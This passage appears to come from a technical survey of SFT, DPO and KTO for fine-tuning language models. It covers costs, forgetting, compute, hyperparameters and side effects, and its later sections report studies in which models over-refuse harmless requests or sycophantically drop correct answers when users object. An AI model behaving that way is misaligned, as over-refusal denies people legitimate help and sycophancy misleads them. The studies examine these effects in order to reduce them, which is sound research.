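|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | "The boots cost $200", with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 | Correct format, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
| 10,000 preference pairs | 568 | Numbered lines that repeat the same sum, with no final answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | 446 | Correct format and the correct answer, $104 |

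The answers in the training data averaged 457 characters. DPO alone made the model write longer answers, but they often rambled. The boots question is only an illustration. The researchers saw the same problem with format when they read 50 answers from each model.

One suggestion is that DPO discourages step-by-step answers because they are very different from what the reference model writes. Lowering β, which lets the trained model move further from the reference model, helped only slightly, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

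The way they made the pairs suggests another cause. A Llama model that had already learned the format from 1,000 demonstrations wrote both answers in each pair, so most pairs probably contrast two answers that open with "Step 1:". DPO raises the probability of the good answer and lowers that of the bad one, and these effects cancel on a shared opening. The model can learn from such pairs which steps are right, but it hardly learns to write steps in the first place. KTO has the same problem early in training if good and bad labels have equal weight, because the good answer raises the probability of "Step 1:" by as much as the bad one lowers it. SFT has no bad answers to cancel the effect, so each demonstration makes "Step 1:" more likely.

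This would explain why Qwen3-4B-Base gained nine points from DPO without SFT in the experiments by Oh and colleagues, since the model already wrote out its solutions and the pairs consisted of its own answers. It may also explain why KTO without SFT did well on GSM8K in the KTO paper, where each prompt contained eight solved examples that showed the format, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues gave no examples in the prompt.

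### What an example costs

Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o for their mathematics data, paying $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference at February 2025 prices. At those prices, $23 buys 10,000 demonstrations, about 20,900 preferences, or a mix of 1,000 demonstrations and about 18,800 preferences. The mix fits their finding that most of the money should go to preferences after some initial SFT. They also simulated demonstration prices from one-fifth to ten times the price of a preference. Spending mainly on SFT was worthwhile only with small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences.

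These figures apply only to short problems. At the same price per token, a reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens would cost about five cents. The price of a preference also seems to cover only GPT-4o's scoring, since a local Llama model wrote the answers. That model had itself needed 1,000 demonstrations.

Human annotation costs hundreds of times more. The researchers cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a preference, so a demonstration costs 0.75 to 1.5 times as much as a preference, although the paper says one to two times. The ratio would be much higher for work that only an expert can do but many people can judge.

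Training cost is negligible compared with the cost of human labels, but significant compared with that of synthetic ones. Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that training costs $0.00001 per example, but their own figures of $1.75 an hour and 10,000 examples an hour give $0.000175. Wang and colleagues measured $0.00002 per example for SFT on a model with 1 billion parameters and $0.0003 for DPO on one with 8 billion. At that DPO rate, training on 10,000 synthetic pairs would cost about $3 and the labels $11, so trying four settings would cost more than the labels. Human labels for the same number of pairs would cost $6,700.

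### Forgetting between stages

A later training stage can undo part of an earlier one. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied this for SFT and DPO in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*.

Suppose a model has a single parameter. Its SFT loss is the parameter's squared distance from 2, and its DPO loss is the parameter's squared distance from 6. If SFT comes first and DPO runs long enough, the parameter ends at 6, where the SFT loss is 16 and the DPO loss is 0. Alternating between the two losses would settle near 4, where each loss is 4 and the total is 8 rather than 16.

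For real losses, the researchers measure how far a model is from the best available compromise:

$$G(\theta) = \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - \min_{\theta'}\left[\mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta') + (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta')\right]$$

Here μ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the DPO loss. For a simplified language model, they prove that there are datasets on which training in sequence leaves this gap above a fixed amount, however long each stage lasts. The theorem shows that serious forgetting can happen, not that it usually does. It also covers DPO followed by SFT, which reverses the standard order but is still common in practice because it happens when a company fine-tunes a finished chat model on its own examples.

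Fernando and colleagues argue that DPO's reference model can't prevent forgetting when DPO follows SFT, because the preference data differs from the SFT data and so does little to protect what the model learned from SFT.

Their remedy is to train on both datasets in a single stage. At each step, ALRIGHT trains on the DPO loss with probability μ and on the SFT loss otherwise. In the simplified setting, its gap shrinks towards zero as training continues. MAXRIGHT trains on whichever loss is further from its best achievable value, after weighting by μ. The alternative of computing both losses at every step increased training time by more than 50% on a model with 1 billion parameters, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took about as long as training in sequence.

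They then tested Llama 3 8B with three different balances between SFT and DPO. Each cell gives the range over the three, in percent. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to one from the preference dataset:

| Training | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 72.7–73.2 | 57.2–65.6 |
| Both losses at every step | 72.3–73.5 | 81.9–88.4 |
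| ALRIGHT | 72.7–75.5 | 85.8–88.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4–74.2 | 83.8–86.6 |

Joint training raised the win rate by at least 18 points. The MMLU results are much less clear. Fernando and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat the others on this test, but they scored slightly lower in two of the six comparisons with sequential training. MMLU is also an indirect measure of forgetting, because the SFT data trained the model to follow instructions, not to answer exam questions.

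### Computation and memory

A training step has two main parts. The forward pass runs the model over a text to get its log-probabilities, and the backward pass computes the gradient. A backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass. The table counts the work for one preference pair with two equally long answers, in units of one forward pass:

| Training | Policy, forward | Policy, backward | Reference model, forward | Total |
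|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen answer | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| DPO on the pair | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| KTO on the two answers separately | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| KTO with $z_0$ fixed at zero | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

KTO needs extra forward passes because both models must also process each mismatched answer to estimate the reference point $z_0$. By this count, DPO takes about 2.7 times as much computation as SFT, which fits the two- to threefold increase that Savage and colleagues reported in their clinical study. KTO takes 1.5 times as much computation as DPO on the same answers.

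DPO and KTO also need memory for the reference model. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, a second copy takes 14 GB. Hugging Face's software can avoid this by computing all the reference log-probabilities before training and then unloading the reference model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also avoids the second copy. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so switching off the added weights recovers the reference model. A batch of KTO answers takes less memory than a batch with the same number of DPO pairs, because each pair contains two answers.

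### Learning rates and batch sizes

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that performance depends more on the learning rate than on any other setting. For KTO, the advice in their paper differs from that in Hugging Face's current documentation:

| Setting | KTO paper | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Start at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Default 10⁻⁶, range 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Answers per update | 8 to 128 | 16 to 128 |
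| Answers processed together | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| Total weight of good answers ÷ total weight of bad ones | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.33 |

The KTO paper's starting learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the usual rate for DPO, because KTO's log-ratios tend to be smaller and so call for larger steps. Hugging Face advises staying at or below 10⁻⁶ for most models when β is 0.1, but the KTO paper's recommended settings for Llama 3 8B without SFT combine that β with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. A short test on the model in question is still necessary.

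The best β for KTO depends on the model's size and whether it has already had SFT. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.01 to 0.1 for larger models that have had SFT, and 0.1 to 1 for smaller models that have not.

KTO estimates $z_0$ separately for each group of answers processed together, so the size of the group matters. Developers often process a few examples at a time and add up the gradients before updating the model. With eight groups of four, each update uses 32 answers, but each estimate of $z_0$ still uses only four. This makes KTO awkward for very long reasoning traces, where there may be only enough memory to process one answer at a time.

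Hugging Face's software also cuts off long traces by default, because it limits each example to 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. If a long solution was labelled bad for a mistake near the end, the cut would remove the mistake, and training would make only the correct steps before it less likely.

### Weighting 1,000 good labels against 10,000 bad ones

Suppose users have marked 1,000 answers good and 10,000 bad. If KTO's weights for good answers ($\lambda_D$) and bad answers ($\lambda_U$) are both 1 and β is 0.1, each answer starts with a gradient weight of 0.025. At that weight, one pass through the data would have a total weight of 25 for making good answers more likely and 250 for making bad answers less likely. If $\lambda_U$ stays at 1, the KTO paper's rule puts $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15, and Hugging Face's puts it between 10 and 13.3. A $\lambda_D$ of 12 would raise the total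 for good answers to 300.

The effect of this correction is clearest for an answer that some users like and others dislike. If a share $p$ of its labels are good, KTO raises its probability overall when

$$p\,\lambda_D > (1-p)\,\lambda_U, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}$$

With equal weights, KTO favours an answer only if it has more than 50% approval. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 10 lowers this threshold to 1/11, or 9.1%, which is the average approval rate in this dataset, so KTO favours answers with above-average approval. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 15 lowers the threshold to 6.3%, so KTO also favours some answers with slightly below-average approval.

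The weights don't solve every problem with unbalanced data. With them, a bad answer mislabelled as good counts 10 to 15 times as much as a good answer mislabelled as bad. A small batch may also contain no good answers, in which case the update only makes answers less likely. The chance of this is 47% for a random batch of eight answers and about 5% for a batch of 32.

### How one setting reversed a result

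Whether DPO works sometimes depends on a setting outside DPO. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, September 2026) describes such a case. The model is a mixture of experts, so most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each of these layers has 64 experts and uses six per token, plus two that are always on, so only 2.8 billion of the model's 16 billion parameters are active at a time.

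Developers normally add a mechanism that spreads the tokens evenly over the experts. *OLMoE* (2024) shows what can happen in pretraining without one. At first, the router in the first layer sent every token to the same expert, and most of the others stayed almost unused. There are two common remedies. One adds a penalty for uneven use to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

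where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives it. The other adds a bias to each expert's score, then lowers it after each step if the expert is overused and raises it if the expert is underused. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that the penalty can harm the main task when its gradient conflicts with the experts' specialisation. Instella-MoE used both remedies.

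The team ran DPO on the Olmo 3 preference pairs, which contrast a strong model's reasoning with a weak model's. Accuracy fell below the SFT model's, although the same recipe had not caused a drop on a dense model (one without separate experts). When they reran DPO with both balancing mechanisms switched off, the average over 12 tests rose from 71.6 to 72.7.

After DPO with balancing on, the router's first choice of expert differed from the SFT model's for 54% of tokens, compared with only 5% when balancing was off.

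The learning rates help explain the difference. Instella-MoE's DPO stage used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, less than a thousandth of the SFT rate, while the balancing biases still changed by 10⁻³ per step. The run lasted about 440 steps, so a bias that always moved in the same direction could have shifted by 0.44. An ordinary weight that moved by the full learning rate at every step would have shifted by less than 0.00004. The balancing mechanism could therefore change the model far more than the preference data did.

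The report gives no scores for the failed run, and the team switched off both mechanisms at once, so it is unclear how large the drop was or which mechanism caused it. In the successful run, the IFEval score still fell from 81.5 to 77.1. The preference pairs probably caused this drop, not the routing, because the dense Olmo 3 model, trained on the same pairs, fell from 81.9 to 77.3 in the same evaluation.

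Hugging Face's documentation recommends the opposite for mixture-of-experts models, which is to keep the balancing penalty during preference training so that the experts stay evenly used. Its default weight for the penalty is ten times the one Instella-MoE used before DPO. Results from one model don't show that this advice is wrong in general. But if DPO lowers the accuracy of such a model, developers should check whether training changed its routing before they blame the preference data or the loss.

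## Effects outside the trained task

Fine-tuning a model to give better answers may also make it give longer ones, refuse harmless requests or abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Some of these effects come from the loss and others from the preferences in the data, but most comparisons of SFT, DPO and KTO change both at once. Where researchers held one of them fixed, the data usually determined whether a behaviour increased or decreased, and the loss affected the size of the change.

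### Factuality, safety, length and variety

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured five qualities on prompts unlike the training data. They started from LLaMA-7B after SFT on general instructions, then trained copies of it with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, using preference data that covered general instructions and harmful requests. They also tried best-of-N sampling, which leaves the SFT model unchanged and picks the answer that a reward model scores highest out of 16.

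A larger Llama model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. Proactivity applies only to harmful requests and measures whether a refusal also offers the user something constructive. Diversity measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ. Each figure below averages two unfamiliar test sets, in percent:

| Quality | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 68 | 76 | 76 |
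| Safety | 50 | 95 | 79 |
| Conciseness | 53 | 28 | 35 |
| Proactivity | 5 | 69 | 30 |
| Diversity | 52 | 51 | 50 |

DPO and KTO gained in factuality and safety but lost in conciseness. The gains and the loss may be connected, because the judge's definition of factuality included completeness, which favours longer answers. Janiak and colleagues also link DPO's high proactivity to the length of its answers. On summaries of Reddit posts, where a separate program checked for unsupported claims, DPO and KTO each scored 81% and SFT scored 76%. When the researchers made the sampling less random, all three scored 83%.

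The safety gap between SFT and the other methods is weak evidence about the loss functions, because the SFT model had seen no safety data. DPO and KTO were trained on the same data, and in the first experiment DPO looked much safer. It complied with 11% of the harmful requests in one unfamiliar set and 2% in the other, compared with 29% and 34% for KTO. But the order reversed when Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2. DPO complied with 42% of requests in both sets, and KTO with 17% and 16%. The paper's conclusion that DPO leads in safety therefore holds for only one of its two models.

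The paper also concludes that PPO best balances conciseness with proactivity, but its tables give conflicting conciseness figures for PPO. When sampling is less random, one table gives a conciseness score of 64% on familiar prompts, and another gives an error rate of 69%, which would mean a score of 31%.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

A method can also do well on one kind of text and badly on the next. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. For summarisation, the preferences concerned informal Reddit posts and the new domain was news articles. These are the percentages of comparisons in which GPT-5-nano preferred the summary by Llama 3.1 8B to a human-written one:

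| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 |
| DPO from base | 85.2 | 38.3 |
| KTO from base | 79.0 | 41.0 |

Karouzos and colleagues call DPO and KTO brittle because their scores drop further from Reddit to news than SFT's does. For a developer who cares about news summaries, though, the news score matters more than the drop, and both methods beat SFT on news. Without SFT first, each method scored at least 10 points lower on news but lost much less on Reddit, so SFT seems to have helped the skill transfer.

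Data from the new domain helped about as much as DPO did. With ordinary news summaries added to its training data, the SFT model scored 57.3 on news, and DPO on the Reddit preferences raised that to 68.5. SFT alone on news summaries written by a stronger model scored 83.4, while SFT and DPO with the same summaries scored 78.5.

Scores barely dropped when models trained on an engineering forum answered questions from a cooking forum, partly because the judge still rated engineering-style answers as helpful. For example, when asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model discussed fat, smoke and burning much as an engineer might. When the researchers told the judge to penalise the wrong forum's style, the scores of the models trained only on engineering questions fell by 3 to 4 points.

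The diversity results are clearer than those of Janiak and colleagues. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 texts and scored how much they differed in meaning. A score of 0 indicates that all 16 were equivalent. SFT on Reddit data scored 0.46, and DPO scored 0.24. Training on the stronger model's summaries lowered the score to 0.07–0.08 for the methods that learn from fixed data, so changing the data reduced variety more than changing the loss did.

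After this training, the DPO model picked up the stronger model's phrasing as well as its quality. About 10% of its summaries contained a stock sequence of phrases beginning "The article discusses", close to the stronger model's own rate, compared with about 0.2% of human summaries. The judge did not penalise the repetition because it was shown only one summary at a time. The repetition may not matter in routine news summaries, but it would in fiction or brainstorming.

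For safety, models were trained on preferences about cybercrime and tested on prompts about violence. After SFT, between 39% and 42% of answers were free of unsafe content, according to an automatic filter. The base models had scored 33% (Llama) and 48% (OLMo 3), so SFT made only Llama safer. KTO applied directly to OLMo 3 reached 76.5%, compared with 58.1% for DPO. SFT may have done worse partly because the preference labels only mark which of two answers is safer. The preferred answer can still be unsafe, and SFT trains the model to reproduce it.

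DPO also undid safety training on OLMo 3. SFT on a stronger model's answers brought the safety score on violence to 95.6%, and DPO on pairs that preferred those same answers lowered it to 63.1%. With KTO and ORPO, the score stayed above 95% on the same data. Since only the loss differed, this is good evidence of a risk specific to DPO. Likelihood displacement may explain the drop, which did not occur on Llama.

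### Refusing too much

A safety score can rise simply because the model refuses more requests of every kind. *Safe at the Margins*, the study of safety training in Singlish, measured both sides. *Safe at the Margins* trained a Llama-based model on safe and unsafe prompts, with these results in percent:

| Training | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
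|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| KTO | 5.5 | 76.5 | 3.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

DPO made the model refuse more than two thirds of safe prompts, but the last row is evidence that the cause was the data rather than the method. Safe prompts had only one answer each, so they could not form pairs, and DPO trained only on unsafe prompts, for which the right response was always a refusal. When KTO after SFT was also restricted to unsafe prompts, it refused 30.6% of safe prompts, compared with 24.0% for DPO after SFT.

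(The toxicity column is less reliable. For SFT, toxic answers and refusals add up to more than 100%, so the classifier must have flagged some refusals as toxic.)

KTO is convenient here because it can use unpaired answers, but DPO can also learn to answer harmless prompts if it is trained on pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) built such pairs in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*. They also showed that one-sided data is just as harmful with SFT. When trained only on refusals, three of their five models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30.

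With helpful answers mixed into the training data, SFT produced models that refused about 90% to 93% of harmful prompts and 14% to 23% of harmless ones. Applying DPO afterwards had no consistent effect. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it lowered refusals of harmless prompts from 18.6% to 13.7% and of harmful ones from 92.4% to 89.5%. For Llama 3 8B, it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 22.0% to 31.3% and of harmful ones from 92.8% to 96.2%. The preference data for both models came from the same collection, so whether DPO raises or lowers refusals depends on the starting model as well as the loss and the data.

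How developers select the preference pairs can considerably change DPO's side effects. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO after SFT made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training, but its accuracy on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. With pairs selected by a standard sampling method, that accuracy fell as low as 51.8%, while the safety score reached 100%.

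Training on preferences unrelated to safety can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) ran DPO on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, starting from SFT models that had learned to refuse such requests. The refusal rate fell by 9.1 points in one model and 6.8 in another, whose late pretraining had included safety material. The decline is unsurprising because people on Chatbot Arena vote mostly for helpful answers, but a developer who tested only helpfulness would miss it.

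DPO can also make refusals less well written, even when refusing is correct. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger. After SFT, 32% to 45% of its refusals were of medium or high quality. Adding DPO reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 11% and kept refusals of harmful ones at 100%, but 94% to 95% of the resulting refusals were low quality. The DPO loss rewards a wider gap between a refusal and a harmful answer, and fluent Hausa does little to widen that gap.

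### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking pairs

The effects of the loss and the data are easiest to separate for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions they could answer correctly, then objected to the answers, for instance by saying that a textbook disagreed. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave up its correct answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO.

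Nothing in the preference data seemed to teach the model to give in to false corrections. Only 11 conversations in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none rewarded giving in to a false correction. The chosen answers also did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones.

The cause was the pair of models that wrote the answers. In half of the data, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. If one model $C$ writes all the chosen answers and another model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

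$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

Training then rewards anything that $C$ does more often than $R$, whether or not anyone wanted it. Blank and colleagues trained 15 student models on answers from different pairs of models and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate well ($R^2$ = 0.76). How sycophancy spreads from ordinary prompts to arguments about facts is still unexplained.

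Next they changed the data and the loss separately. With DPO on the Qwen pairs alone, the student's rate was 35%. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, it was 0.6%. On the original dataset, KTO and five other preference losses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while SFT on the chosen answers increased it less than half as much as DPO did. So the sycophancy came from the data, and losses that use rejected answers, not just DPO, amplified it.

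A rate of 0.6% is not necessarily good, because the test counts only correct answers that the model abandons. A model that never changed its answers would score zero, even if it kept wrong answers after valid corrections.

Filtering out the 60,000 pairs most closely associated with the sycophancy did not remove it, because no small group of examples was responsible. Drawing answers from many models works better. Tülu 3's original preference data, built that way, slightly lowered that model's sycophancy, while pairs from the two Qwen models more than doubled it. This increase is a hidden drawback of the cheap single-pair recipe that produced much of Olmo 3's preference data.

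### Copying another model's habits

If unwanted habits transfer so easily, developers should be able to transfer wanted ones on purpose. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AGENTHABIT*, using agents doing everyday tasks such as planning a trip. They described each model by 23 habits, including when it asks the user questions, how often it searches the web and whether it states its assumptions. They then trained Gemma 4 12B to behave more like Claude Opus 5, the model least like it in their set.

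SFT used 258 records of Opus carrying out tasks. DPO preferred those records to Gemma's own on the same tasks. On 17 new tasks, the results were close to what chance would produce:

| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Habits closer to Opus | 10 | 11 |
| Habits farther from Opus | 12 | 10 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 2 |
| Overall similarity to Opus (0.604 before training) | 0.601 | 0.607 |

No individual habit showed a statistically significant change after correction for the number of tests. The margins of error are narrow enough to make it unlikely that either method closed more than about a tenth of the gap between the two models.

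The result shows that copying a few hundred records is not enough, but the training was very light, with only 27 SFT updates to a small set of added weights. The losses themselves may also have hindered transfer. SFT spreads its effect over every token the agent wrote, and a decision such as whether to ask a question first takes up very few of them. DPO adds up log-ratios over the whole record. If each token in a 5,000-token chosen answer becomes 1% more likely, the answer's log-ratio rises by about 50. With β at 0.1, the gradient weight then falls to about 1% of its starting value, so training can almost stop before the model has learned any particular habit.

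Another difficulty is that Gemma is trained on actions that follow Opus's earlier actions, but at test time it has to continue from its own. LEAP avoided this in the household simulation by having a teacher correct the student's own attempts, and SFT worked very well there.

Plain instructions changed some habits much more than training did. When Song and colleagues told Gemma to use decorative symbols heavily, the share of tasks in which it did so rose from 3% to 97%. But an instruction to handle missing information differently had no effect.

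In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), imitation did change what a model said. The researchers added about 2,800 answers, most of them written by experts in Islamic ethics and law, to the 2.9 million examples in the SFT stage of a 4-billion-parameter model. On 150 new questions, three of the experts preferred the new model's answers in 51.3% of judgements and the original model's in 14.4%. They often disagreed about individual questions, but each favoured the new model overall. The questions covered much the same topics as the training data, whereas AgentHabit tested habits across unrelated tasks.

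Sencar and colleagues then added 5,400 preference pairs to the model's DPO stage. The experts preferred the resulting model in 28.0% of judgements and the version without those pairs in 20.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts had written the preferred answer in 91% of the pairs, and SFT had probably already trained the model on most of those answers, so the pairs added little except examples of answers to avoid.
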